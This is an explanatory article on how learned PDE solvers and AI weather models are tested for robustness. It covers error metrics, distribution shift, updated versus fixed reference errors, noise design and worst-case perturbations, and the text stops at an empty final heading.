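# Testing the robustness of learned PDE solvers: perturbations, distribution shift and how to measure degradation

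## Learned PDE solvers and how they are usually tested

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates of change of an unknown function of several variables, usually position and time. Scientists and engineers use PDEs to describe phenomena such as heat, fluids, sound and electric fields. A learned PDE solver is a neural network trained to return a PDE's solution from its inputs, in place of the numerical methods used for decades. It is also called a surrogate because it replaces the full simulation.

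### From inputs to solutions

Heat flow in a metal rod is about the simplest example. Write u(x, t) for the temperature at position x and time t. In suitable units the heat equation is

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x ( k(x) ∂u/∂x ) + f(x, t)

where k(x) is how well the rod conducts heat at x, and f is any heat that an outside source supplies. Leaving the source aside, the temperature at a point rises when more heat flows in from one side than flows out at the other.

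Solving the equation for the temperature also requires the initial state (the temperature along the rod at the start) and the boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the two ends, such as a fixed temperature or insulation. The coefficient k, the source f and the domain are inputs too. For a rod the domain is just a length, but for a plate or a wing it is a whole shape. The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow and appear throughout the testing literature, have the same kinds of input, with viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, as a coefficient.

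Most of these inputs are functions, and so is the solution. Solving a PDE means applying a map from input functions to an output function, called the solution operator. A neural operator is a learned PDE solver that approximates this map. *Neural Operator* (2021) describes the general architecture, which composes linear integral operators and nonlinear functions and uses the same weights for any grid on which the input is sampled.

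The map a solver learns can be nonlinear even when the PDE is linear. One example is steady heat flow in a plate, −∇·(a∇u) = f, with the temperature u held at zero around the edge. The same equation describes water seeping through rock, and under the name Darcy flow it is a standard test problem. It is linear in u, so doubling the source f doubles the solution. But doubling the coefficient a halves the solution, so the map from a to u is not linear. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) make this point about the operator they set out to learn in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*.

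Few PDEs have solutions that can be written as a formula, so in practice people compute approximate solutions. A finite difference method, for instance, approximates each derivative using differences between values at neighbouring grid points, then solves the resulting algebraic equations. Finer grids give more accurate solutions but take longer to compute. A method like this is called the reference solver when its solutions are treated as the correct answers for a learned solver.

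### Training on a reference solver's output

Training starts with choosing which inputs to draw. For Darcy flow, Li and colleagues generated random coefficient fields that take only two values, 12 and 3, in irregular patches across a square, like a plate made of two materials. They kept the source at 1 everywhere and computed the solution for each field with a finite difference solver on a 421 × 421 grid. Each field and its solution form one training pair. The network predicts solutions for a batch of fields, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch with the solver's solutions. In their standard set-up, this repeats for 500 passes over 1,000 pairs.

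In symbols, the aim is to find weights θ that minimise

E over a ~ μ of C( G_θ(a), G†(a) )

where G† is the true solution operator, G_θ is the network, C is the measure of mismatch, and μ is the probability distribution from which the inputs come. A good deal hangs on μ. A plate of three materials, or a source that varies from place to place, never comes up under the μ just described. Such inputs contribute nothing to the average, and training puts no direct pressure on the network to get them right.

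Learned solvers are trained to solve many similar problems quickly. Li and colleagues, for example, inferred the initial state of a fluid flow from sparse, noisy observations at a later time, using a statistical method that had to solve the Navier–Stokes equations 30,000 times. On a 256 × 256 grid, each solve took 2.2 seconds with the conventional solver and 0.005 seconds with the trained network, or over 18 hours in total against 2.5 minutes. Generating the data and training the network took 12 hours, so the network saves about six hours on the first such problem and nearly 18 on each later one. Both solvers ran on a graphics processor, which makes the comparison fairer than some. The savings still depend on the choice of conventional solver, and Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, points out that classical methods rewritten for modern accelerators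 can be surprisingly competitive.

### The main designs

*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) stress-tests three neural operators, chosen because they work by quite different mechanisms. The same three are also common elsewhere.

The Fourier neural operator (FNO), which Li and colleagues proposed, stacks four layers. Each layer splits its input into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longest waves by learned weights, discards the rest and transforms the result back to physical space. A parallel path applies a learned linear map at each point, and a nonlinear function acts on the sum of the two. The nonlinear functions can restore some of the finer detail lost with the shorter waves.

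*DeepONet* (2019) uses two networks. The branch network takes the input function's values at a fixed set of sensor points and returns coefficients b₁, …, b_N. The trunk network takes a location x and returns values t₁(x), …, t_N(x). The prediction at x is the sum of the products b_k t_k(x), so every solution a trained DeepONet can produce is a linear combination of the same N functions, as *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) explains.

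*Convolutional Neural Operators for robust and accurate learning of PDEs* (Raonić, Molinaro and colleagues, 2023) introduced the convolutional neural operator (CNO). The CNO adapts convolutional networks from image processing, which combine each point with its near neighbours at several resolutions in turn. In an ordinary convolutional network, the nonlinear steps create detail too fine for the grid, which reappears as spurious coarse patterns (aliasing). To limit this, the CNO moves to a finer grid before each nonlinear step, then filters out the excess detail and returns to the original grid.

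PDE foundation models follow the approach of large language models. They are trained once on many equations, then adjusted to a new one with a few examples (fine-tuning). *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models* (Polymathic AI Collaboration, 2023) was an early attempt that trained a single network on several physical systems at once. *POSEIDON* (Herde, Raonić and colleagues, 2024) pretrained a model on six fluid-flow operators and fine-tuned it on 15 other tasks. In the median case, the model matched an FNO trained from scratch on 1,024 examples after fine-tuning on about 20.

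Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) also solve PDEs, but a PINN usually represents only one solution. It takes a position and a time and returns the solution's value there, and it is trained to satisfy the equation for one particular set of inputs. A new set requires retraining (Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues, 2022, *PDEBENCH*), so the question of how the trained network handles unfamiliar inputs hardly arises. The label "physics-informed" does not always mean a PINN, because the equation can also serve as a training signal for a neural operator. Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations*, fine-tuned POSEIDON this way.

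### Measuring the error

The most common measure is the relative L2 error, which is the root mean square of the prediction error divided by the root mean square of the true solution. Suppose the true temperatures at four points are 10, 20, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, and the network predicts 11, 18, 22 and 44. The errors are 1, −2, 2 and 4, and their root mean square is √(25/4) = 2.5. The root mean square of the true values is √(2500/4) = 25, so the relative L2 error is 2.5/25 = 0.1, or 10%.

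Relative error depends on the zero point of the units. In kelvin, every true value is larger by about 273 but the errors are the same, so the same prediction has a relative error below 1%. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dividing by the spread of the true field around its own mean, so that predicting the mean everywhere scores 1. The example above then scores about 0.23 on either temperature scale. Papers also define error differently, so their percentages are seldom directly comparable. Raonić and colleagues and Medvedev and colleagues both report the median of a relative L1 error, which uses absolute errors instead of the squared errors in L2. Köhler adds that even "normalised root-mean-square error" is ambiguous unless a paper states the order of averaging and whether each physical quantity has its own normalisation.

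Many learned solvers for time-dependent equations make one-step predictions. They take the current state, or the last few states, and return the state a fixed interval later. To forecast further, one feeds each prediction back in as input, which is called a rollout. One-step error is the error in a single prediction made from correct input. In a rollout, the network soon works only from its own earlier output, so errors can build up. Some models, including one version of the FNO, instead predict a whole stretch of time at once, but the length of that stretch must be fixed in advance.

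### The held-out test

Researchers usually test a learned solver by drawing extra inputs from the training distribution μ, solving them with the same reference solver, keeping them out of training, and reporting the average or median error. Li and colleagues used 200 such cases. Shikhman used 64 for each trained model's baseline. Ohana and colleagues split their simulations at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Such test cases are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same range of conditions as the training data. The test catches a network that has only memorised its training pairs, and if future inputs also come from μ, it measures the error the user can expect.

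The usual test error measures agreement with the reference solver, which is slightly different from accuracy relative to the exact solution. Köhler gives a diffusion example in which a model trained on a crude solver's output is closer to the exact solution than that solver over part of the frequency range. Scoring the model against the crude solver would count this improvement as error.

Tables of results can also seem to test changed conditions when they do not. Li and colleagues report that one version of the FNO had an error of 0.9% on fluid flow at a viscosity of 10⁻³ and 19% at 10⁻⁴, or 8% at 10⁻⁴ with ten times as much training data. Each figure comes from a separate network trained and tested at the same viscosity, and the forecasts ran to different end times. The figures show that the less viscous flow is harder to learn, but they do not measure how a network trained at 10⁻³ would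 perform at 10⁻⁴.

Benchmarks have grown mostly by adding equations. Takamoto and colleagues released PDEBench in 2022 with 35 datasets covering 11 PDEs, while the closest earlier collection had four physical systems. PDEBench also added measures of physical plausibility, such as whether a prediction conserves the same quantities as the true solution. Takamoto and colleagues called extrapolation to unseen time steps and parameters "important but underexplored". The Well followed in 2024 with 16 datasets and 15 terabytes of simulations, including supernovae and polymer flows. APEBench, by Köhler and colleagues, focuses on rollouts and covers 46 configurations.

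The wider range of problems was useful because testing on only one could favour the wrong model for another. In the one-step results that Ohana and colleagues report, where lower scores are better, the FNO scored 0.51 on sound scattering through a maze, while a modernised convolutional network scored 0.015. On scattering from a staircase-shaped surface, the FNO scored 0.0005 and the convolutional network 0.028. All these scores are in-distribution, however, and Shikhman wrote in 2026 that in-distribution error still often dominates evaluation.

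The term "out-of-distribution" is a little ambiguous for foundation models. Herde and colleagues apply it to all 15 of their tasks, which are out-of-distribution relative to the pretraining data, but the model then sees examples of each task during fine-tuning. Medvedev and colleagues point out that in the Poisson task (steady heat flow in a uniform plate), the fine-tuning examples and the test cases follow the same distribution, so for the fine-tuned model this is an ordinary held-out test.

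Some papers also test outside the training distribution. Raonić and colleagues reported out-of-distribution errors alongside in-distribution ones as early as 2023, and on one transport problem a transformer's error rose from under 1% to 875%. Medvedev and colleagues built such a test for their Poisson task by changing only the source, keeping the equation, domain and boundary condition the same. Their training sources were sums of smooth, rounded blobs, and the usual test used 240 held-out cases of the same kind. They then added 50 cases with sources unlike blobs, such as checkerboards, spirals, stripes and random polygons.

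Such a difference between the conditions in training and those in testing or use is called a distribution shift. The error measured on the 240 blobs can't be assumed to hold for the checkerboards, a plate with an insulated edge, a fluid with half the viscosity, or an initial state measured with noisy instruments. Robustness tests measure how the error changes when conditions differ from those in training.

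## What robustness means when the correct answer changes with the input

Perturbing the input to a PDE can change the correct solution, so a tester needs the correct solution for the perturbed input to measure how much the perturbation raises a solver's error. If the heat source in a rod becomes 10% stronger, for example, the temperatures change too, and a solver that kept its old output would be wrong. In image classification, a slightly noisy photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so the tester can reuse the original label, and a good classifier keeps its output. Most work on adversarial perturbations (small changes chosen to cause errors) assumes that the correct answer stays the same in this way.

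### Three ways to score a perturbed prediction

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) separates three quantities that a robustness test might measure. In the notation used here, F is the learned solver, G is the reference solver, x is the whole input function and d is the perturbation. The bars ‖ ‖ denote a function's size, such as its root mean square.

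| Quantity | Definition | What the new prediction is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Output change | ‖F(x + d) − F(x)‖ | The network's old prediction |
| Fixed-reference error | ‖F(x + d) − G(x)‖ | The old correct solution |
| Updated-reference error | ‖F(x + d) − G(x + d)‖ | The new correct solution |

For a classifier that labels the original image correctly, the three errors agree, because F(x), G(x) and G(x + d) are all the same label. For a PDE, they can differ a lot. If the network is perfect (F = G), the updated-reference error is zero, while the other two equal ‖G(x + d) − G(x)‖, which is how far the true solution moved.

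Sun argues for judging neural operators by the updated-reference error. This takes more compute, since every perturbed input needs another run of the reference solver, but there are substitutes that take less. According to Sun, Adesoji and Chen (2022) looked up the stored solution of the nearest input already solved for two of their test equations. Another option is to measure how far the prediction is from satisfying the PDE (the residual), which needs no reference solution. But a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error, and many networks return only the final state, so the time derivatives can't be computed.

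### A rod with a stronger heat source

A one-dimensional Poisson problem shows how far apart the three quantities can be. Let s be the position along a rod of length 1, with both ends held at temperature zero. The steady temperature u satisfies

−u″(s) = f(s)

If the source is f(s) = π² sin(πs), the solution is u(s) = sin(πs), with a peak of 1 in the middle. Making the source 10% stronger gives u(s) = 1.10 sin(πs). Every solution here is a multiple of sin(πs), so the multiplier alone describes it.

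We can compare three solvers. The first is perfect. The second is an ordinary network whose answer is 2% too high for the original source and responds too weakly to the change. The third is an insensitive network that gives the same answer before and after the change.

| Solver | Original source | Stronger source | Output change | Fixed-reference error | Updated-reference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
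| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary network | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Insensitive network | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Output change and fixed-reference error both rank the insensitive network best and the perfect solver worst. If the source really is stronger, only the updated-reference error ranks them correctly.

### The error operator

Sun bases the definition of robustness on the error operator, E = F − G. It maps an input to the whole error field, so E(x) is the prediction minus the correct solution at every point. For a small perturbation,

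E(x + d) ≈ E(x) + DE(d), where DE = DF − DG

DF and DG, the derivatives of the two solvers, are linear maps that take a small change in a solver's input to the resulting change in that solver's output. In the rod example they are single numbers. The true multiplier rises by 0.10 when the source rises by 0.10, so DG = 1. The ordinary network's multiplier rises by 0.06, so DF = 0.6 and DE = −0.4. The insensitive network has DF = 0 and DE = −1.

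A test that measures only the size of DF would therefore rate the insensitive network as the most robust of the three. Sun gives the example of StablePDENet (Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method for neural operators and reports the size of DF as a measure of stability. A good solver needs DF close to DG, and for some equations DG is large.

Sun uses "generalization" for the size of the error at a given input, ‖E(x)‖, and "robustness" for how that error grows when the input changes. A network that returned temperatures 0.3 too high for every source would generalize badly but be perfectly robust, because its error would never change, so a robustness score is hard to interpret without the baseline error.

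Growth also depends on the direction of the perturbation. The ordinary network's error goes from +0.02 to −0.02 when the source gets stronger, so the error field has moved by 0.04 but is no larger. Now weaken the source by 10% instead. If the network's response stays linear, it predicts 0.96 where the truth is 0.90, and its error has tripled to 0.06. To first order, the change in squared error is

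½‖E(x + d)‖² − ½‖E(x)‖² ≈ ⟨E(x), DE(d)⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two fields point by point and averaging. The error grows if the change has the same sign as the existing error, broadly speaking, and shrinks if it has the opposite sign. Sun's preferred local measure is the steepest growth over all small perturbations of a given size, so a direction in which errors happen to cancel doesn't help the network's score.

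### A changed problem or a misread input

All of this assumes that the source actually got stronger. Suppose instead that it stayed the same and the sensor read 10% too high. The network receives the same numbers, x + d, but the true multiplier is still 1.00. The fixed-reference error is now the right measure, and it is 10% for a perfect solver. The solver's residual is still zero, because its output satisfies the equation for the misread source.

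The error under a misread input splits into two parts:

F(x + d) − G(x) = [F(x + d) − G(x + d)] + [G(x + d) − G(x)]

The first bracket is the network's own error on the input it received. The second, which doesn't depend on the network, is the change in the true solution caused by the sensor's error. For the ordinary network, the sum is −0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08. Reporting only the 0.08 would wrongly attribute the sensor's contribution to the network, whose own error partly cancelled it.

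The effect of a misreading depends on its shape. Solving the Poisson equation divides each wave by the square of its angular frequency, so a fine ripple with the same height as the 10% over-reading, d(s) = 0.1π² sin(10πs), changes the solution by only 0.001 sin(10πs). A perfect solver given the rippled input therefore errs by 0.1%. If a network's prediction moved by 1% under the same ripple, it would pass on ten times as much of the noise as the exact solution does. So it makes sense to report the reference solver's error on the same misread inputs next to the network's.

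A network can do better than a perfect solver here only if it has information beyond x + d, which doesn't show whether the source changed or the sensor failed. For example, if real sources are smooth and sensor noise is rough, a network trained on noisy inputs paired with the original solutions can learn to filter out the noise, but it may also filter out real changes.

Sun trained some networks on randomly perturbed inputs paired with the original solutions and others on perturbed inputs paired with recomputed solutions, then searched for perturbations that raised the updated-reference error. On Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid whose waves steepen, these perturbations increased the loss by an average of 0.043 for the network trained on original solutions, 0.008 for the one trained on recomputed solutions, and 0.009 for one with neither kind of training. Training the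 network to disregard perturbations therefore made it much worse at following real changes in the solution.

For Darcy flow, however, training on the original solutions did slightly better than training on recomputed ones (increases of 3.7 and 4.8 millionths), and both did better than the untreated network (9.7 millionths). One possible reason is that small changes in a Darcy coefficient field barely change the solution, so the original solution remains a nearly correct target.

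### When small differences should grow

In heat flow, a perturbation to the initial state should often have almost no effect on a solver's forecast. In a rod with unit conductivity, no source and both ends held at zero, an initial temperature of sin(πs) falls to 37% of its height by time 0.1, while an initial ripple of sin(10πs) almost disappears. Two starting states that differ only by that ripple should therefore give practically identical forecasts for that time.

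Chaotic equations behave in the opposite way. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes wrinkling flame fronts among other things, is

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂s − ∂²u/∂s² − ∂⁴u/∂s⁴

The second-derivative term has the opposite sign to the one in the heat equation, so it amplifies waves, while the fourth-derivative term damps them. On a nearly flat state, a small wave of wavenumber k (2π divided by its wavelength) grows at a rate k² − k⁴, so waves with k below 1 grow and shorter ones die out. The nonlinear term transfers energy from the long waves to the short ones, which keeps the solution bounded but irregular. On a long enough domain, two solutions that start almost the same end up completely different. A network whose predictions for the two converged would therefore be wrong, even though it would look very stable.

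Shikhman added small perturbations to the state in this equation and reported the degradation ratio, which is the error under a stressor divided by the error on ordinary test cases. The average ratio was 0.967 for the FNO, 0.966 for DeepONet and 1.000 for the CNO, compared with 1.018 to 1.050 on the Navier–Stokes equations. Ratios of about 1 or less are strikingly low for an equation known for its sensitivity. One possible explanation is that the networks suppress the chaos, and the perturbation with it.

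That may be right, but the ratios show only that the error did not grow. Suppose a network has a baseline error of 20% and doesn't respond to the perturbation, while the true solution moves by 5%. If the movement is unrelated to the existing error, the updated-reference error is √(0.20² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.206, and the ratio is 1.03. A network that followed the movement exactly would have a ratio of 1.00. With a baseline error this large, the ratio is nearly the same whether the network tracks the chaos or suppresses it.

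The equation itself also damps some noise. At k = 3 the formula gives a rate of 9 − 81 = −72, so the short waves in random grid-point noise disappear almost at once from the true solution. The longest-lived part needs time to grow, and Shikhman's networks predict only a short interval ahead. A more direct check would be to run both solvers from x and from x + d over a long rollout, then compare the gap between the network's two forecasts with the gap between the reference solver's two. Meteorologists have done essentially this with AI weather models.

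### The butterfly effect in AI weather models

Very small disturbances in the atmosphere grow so fast that, according to theory and simulations, no improvement in measurement could extend weather forecasts much beyond two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. It is stronger than ordinary chaos, in which differences grow at a steady exponential rate and halving the initial error always extends the forecast by the same amount. With the butterfly effect, smaller disturbances grow faster, so each further halving extends the forecast by less.

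Unlike the solvers described so far, most AI weather models learn from reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a conventional model. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small disturbance removed, so the correct response to a perturbation has to come from a conventional model.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested the AI model Pangu-Weather with perturbations of different sizes. It broadly agreed with physics-based models when the perturbations were as large as current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, but it completely missed the rapid early growth of tiny perturbations. Taken at face value, its forecasts implied that better measurements could extend the range of prediction without limit.

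In a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran six AI models and a conventional model, ICON, each from five starting states whose differences were 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. They measured the spread of the five forecasts by the variance of the wind. In ICON's finest-grid run, the spread grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, it grew slowly from the start, as it would for large perturbations, or shrank slightly at first.

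GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some faster growth, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise, probably from the reduced precision they use on graphics processors. On an ordinary processor, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed no fast growth. The fast growth was also in the wrong place. ICON's differences first grew where rain was falling, and none of the AI models reproduced that. GraphCast came closest to ICON's growth rate, so a test that compared only the size of the two gaps would have overrated it. The full error field, E(x + d), would also show growth in the wrong place.

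Newer models generate several different forecasts from one starting state by drawing random noise internally. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models with the European weather centre's conventional 50-member ensemble. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of these differences at small scales.

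The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. At wavelengths of about 400 km, NeuralGCM's ensemble version started with less than a tenth of the conventional ensemble's spread and did not catch up. The other three started near the level at which the conventional ensemble had already stopped growing, so rapid growth was not expected at that scale. Internal noise is also much larger than a butterfly-sized disturbance, so Selz and Craig held GenCast's random noise fixed and changed only the starting state.

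### Why the models miss it, and whether that is a fault

Selz and Craig think the training data are probably responsible. They estimate that the atmospheric states in those data differ from the real atmosphere by about a thousand times as much as the perturbations in their test. A model trained on such imprecise inputs with a squared-error loss does best by averaging over the true states each input could represent, and that average barely changes when the input changes by 0.1%.

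Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, but to missing detail rather than measurement error. They used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a simple chaotic model with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. All their networks had the same architecture and squared-error loss. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at ten times the numerical solver's time step, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. When the training data included every variable at every solver step, a butterfly-like effect appeared, and the forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse. These data contain no measurement error, so it can't be what removed the effect here. The loss function can't be the main cause either, since it was the same throughout.

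Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network showed slow growth and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network showed rapid, butterfly-like growth but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the Lorenz one because the 1-hour network makes 24 predictions for every one by the 24-hour network, so accumulated error may explain some of the lost range. The 1-hour network's forecasts also contain more small-scale variation than physics allows, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not go as far as calling its behaviour the real butterfly effect.

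They also point out that a model can be chaotic without reproducing the butterfly effect. The AI forecasts do diverge when the starting state changes, but the rate doesn't depend on the size of the change. Selz and Craig likewise found that after about two days the spread grew at a similar rate in every model, AI or conventional.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard the missing effect as a feature for predicting large-scale weather some days ahead, but a bug for representing atmospheric physics. That seems right, and it fits the earlier point about choosing a reference. An input that leaves out the fast, small-scale motions is compatible with more than one future, so if the goal is the best large-scale forecast from that input, a prediction that hardly responds to a tiny change may be correct.

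Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the fault harms everyday forecasts, because current uncertainty about the starting state is far larger than a butterfly-sized disturbance. They estimate that the effect would begin to dominate if that uncertainty fell to about a tenth of its current level, though it may already matter in rare situations such as severe thunderstorms over North America. The fault matters more when deciding whether to pay for better observations, because as the initial uncertainty shrinks, ICON's forecast range levels off at 12 to 13 days, while Pangu-Weather's keeps increasing.

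## Small input perturbations: random, structured and worst-case

A perturbation test slightly changes one of a learned solver's inputs and measures how much the solver's error grows. The equation, its parameters and the domain stay as they were in training. The tester chooses an input, such as the initial state or the source, applies a perturbation of a set size, and checks that the perturbed input is still physically possible. The tester then compares the learned solver's prediction with the solution recomputed for the perturbed input, or with the original solution if the perturbation represents measurement error.

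The main difficulty is choosing the perturbation, because a solver can stay accurate under one kind and fail badly under another of the same size.

### Random noise

Random noise represents the errors of measuring instruments. The simplest version adds to each grid value an independent random number whose standard deviation is some percentage of the input's root mean square. Multiplicative noise changes each value by a random percentage. It suits instruments whose errors grow with the reading, but it leaves zeros unchanged.

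Ideally, the noise level matches the instrument's error. If a heat-flux sensor is accurate to 2%, the result at 2% matters most, and results at 5% and 10% show how much margin there is. Papers more often use a series of round-number levels. *Single vs. Multiple Branches in DeepONet and S-DeepONet* (2025) tests noise from 3% to 15% on a problem that couples heat and mechanical deformation, with 100 noisy versions of each test input to limit the influence of any single draw. *Local gradient neural operator* (2026) applies multiplicative noise of up to 10% with five random seeds. Its error bars cover only 0.3 standard deviations, so they look much tighter than ordinary ones.

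Growth in error should be read alongside the baseline error. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which networks inferred the source of a tsunami from gauge readings with artificial noise. The ordinary FNO had little accuracy to lose because its error was high even at the lowest noise level. An FNO trained with a different method was far more accurate but got worse as the noise increased.

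### Why noise should be defined as a function

The effect of independent noise also depends on the grid. On a finer grid, the noise has the same root mean square but includes shorter waves, so each of the longer waves gets a smaller share of the variance. Many PDEs smooth short waves away, and for these the same "10% noise" disturbs the true solution less on a finer grid.

The Poisson problem for the rod shows by how much. Recall that a source sin(πks) gives the solution

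u(s) = sin(πks) / (πk)²

Now write noise on n grid points as a sum of n such waves with heights a₁, …, aₙ. Its mean square is half the sum of the a_k². If the noise is independent from point to point and has root mean square σ, every wave gets an equal share on average, which makes a_k² about 2σ²/n. The mean square of the change in the solution is then

½ Σ (2σ²/n) / (πk)⁴ ≈ σ² / (90n)

because the sum of 1/k⁴ is very nearly π⁴/90. The root mean square change is therefore σ/√(90n), which halves each time the number of grid points is multiplied by four. For the source used earlier, π² sin(πs), the figures are as follows.

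| Perturbation, each 10% of the source's root mean square | Change in the exact solution |
|---|---|
| Independent noise, 64 points | 1.3% |
| Independent noise, 256 points | 0.65% |
| Independent noise, 1,024 points | 0.33% |
| Source 10% too strong everywhere, any grid | 10% |

Two papers that both report results for 10% noise may therefore have used quite different tests. Testers can avoid this by defining the noise as a function first and then sampling it on the grid. One way is to fix a correlation length, the distance over which neighbouring values tend to be similar. Sun generates the initial states for Burgers' equation this way, smoothing independent noise over a length of 0.03. A tester can make perturbations in the same way and then rescale them to the intended size. The test is then practically the same on any grid fine enough to resolve the correlation length.

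Independent errors make sense when each error comes from a separate sensor. Twenty thermometers produce twenty independent errors regardless of the simulation grid's resolution, so the tester should draw one error per thermometer and interpolate these errors to the grid.

The measure of a perturbation's size can also depend on the grid. The square root of the sum of squares does, unlike the root mean square. On a 64 × 64 grid it is 64 times the root mean square, so a fixed limit on it allows smaller perturbations as the grid gets finer. Sun avoids this by defining all perturbation sizes as norms of functions. A limit on the largest value at any point is also stable across grids, but under it a narrow spike counts as equally large as an offset of the whole field of the same height.

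### Smooth, localized and missing data

Many real disturbances aren't independent from point to point. A badly calibrated instrument reads too high everywhere, which a test can represent with a constant or slowly varying offset. A local fault affects a group of neighbouring sensors, which a bump can represent. The test needs to specify the size of the offset, or the height, width and position of the bump, preferably in physical units.

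Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, tested a DeepONet on Burgers' equation with bumps meant to represent noise in a cluster of sensors or calibration drift in one region. The bumps were up to 0.3 high, or 30–60% of a typical initial state's peak, so they were not very small. They were 5 grid points wide on a 64-point grid, or about 0.49 on a domain of length 2π. On a 256-point grid, 5 grid points would be a quarter as wide.

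The DeepONet's error was 3.27% on clean inputs and 12.15% with the most damaging bumps a search found, measured against the recomputed solutions. Including randomly placed bumps in the training data cut the error with the worst bumps to 4.53% but raised the clean error to 3.97%. The best defence, which combined targeted training data with an input filter, had an error of 1.21% on clean inputs and 0.83% with the worst bumps found. The true worst-case error can't be lower than the clean error on the same inputs, because a bump of height zero was allowed, so either the two figures come from different inputs or the search missed worse bumps.

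Missing data represents broken sensors or too few of them. The natural measure of the perturbation's size is the fraction of readings removed, but their pattern also matters. If the source in a rod is smooth, interpolation can replace scattered readings with little loss, but removing the same number of adjacent readings around the source's peak may remove most of the information the solver needs.

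A standard DeepONet needs a value at every sensor point and an FNO needs a full grid, so missing values have to be filled in before the network runs. The test then measures the combined error of the filling method and the network. Running the reference solver on the same filled-in input separates the two errors, just as it separated the sensor's error from the network's when the source was misread.

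### Keeping the input physically possible

A perturbed input should still describe a problem that has a solution. Conductivity must stay positive, for example, and independent noise can push it below zero. Adding the noise to the logarithm of the conductivity avoids this. Clipping negative values also works, but it changes the size of the perturbation, so the tester should measure it again.

Some constraints apply to the whole field. If a plate has insulated edges, a steady temperature exists only when the sources and sinks of heat cancel, so a perturbation to the source must average to zero. In an incompressible fluid, the flow into any small region must equal the flow out, and noise added separately to each velocity component breaks this rule. Sun perturbs the vorticity (the local rate of rotation) in a two-dimensional flow and derives from it a velocity that satisfies the rule. If the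 ends of a rod are held at zero temperature, a perturbation to its initial temperature should also be zero there. A sum of sine waves that are each zero at both ends meets this condition.

For Darcy flow, where the coefficient is 3 or 12 everywhere, Sun's perturbations only switch grid cells from one value to the other, and their size is the number of cells switched, from 100 to 875. *FEDONet* (2025) instead adds noise to a mask, an input that marks out a shape, and reports that a DeepONet's errors are streaky and grow with the noise. A mask normally takes only two values, so a noisy one doesn't correspond to any definite shape. Such a test can show how a network reacts to a corrupted file, but there is no new correct solution to compare the prediction with.

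### Why random tests can miss the worst case

A worst-case test uses optimization to search for the perturbation of a given size that produces the largest error. This error can be far larger than any that random noise produces.

Suppose a network's error responds to only one pattern in the input, so that a perturbation d changes the error by c⟨v, d⟩. Here d is the vector of the perturbation's n grid values, v is a unit vector in the direction of the pattern, c is a constant, and ⟨v, d⟩ is the dot product. A perturbation of length r along v changes the error by cr. If the perturbation is random instead, its squared length r² is spread evenly over all n directions on average, so its component along v is typically about r/√n and the error changes by only about cr/√n.

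On a 64 × 64 grid, n is 4,096 and √n is 64. If the worst perturbation adds 32 percentage points to the error, a typical random one of the same size adds half a point. Drawing more random perturbations hardly helps to find the worst case, because one with even half its effect would be about 32 standard deviations from the average. The gap is smaller if the network is sensitive in more directions. With 16 equally sensitive directions, the ratio of worst-case to typical random effect falls from 64 to 16.

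The same result is well known for classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier with d inputs withstands random noise about √d times larger than the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries don't curve too sharply, and also covers an intermediate case in which the search for the worst perturbation is restricted to a random subset of directions. For PDEs, a tester could restrict the search to smooth perturbations that a real fault might cause.

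Smooth random noise is a harsher test than independent noise if the sensitive pattern is smooth, because the noise is concentrated in fewer directions. But it almost completely misses a rapidly oscillating pattern. Sun found that the worst perturbations for Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations were visibly more oscillatory than those from weaker searches. According to Sun's analysis, the network and the solver can respond similarly to the most influential patterns but often respond differently to more oscillatory ones.

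Random tests are more realistic than worst-case tests for ordinary sensor noise, because the noise isn't chosen to increase the network's error. Worst-case tests matter if someone might tamper with the inputs, or if an optimiser uses the network to find the best design or the most likely source. The optimiser may select an input precisely because the network is wrong there.

### Worst-case results

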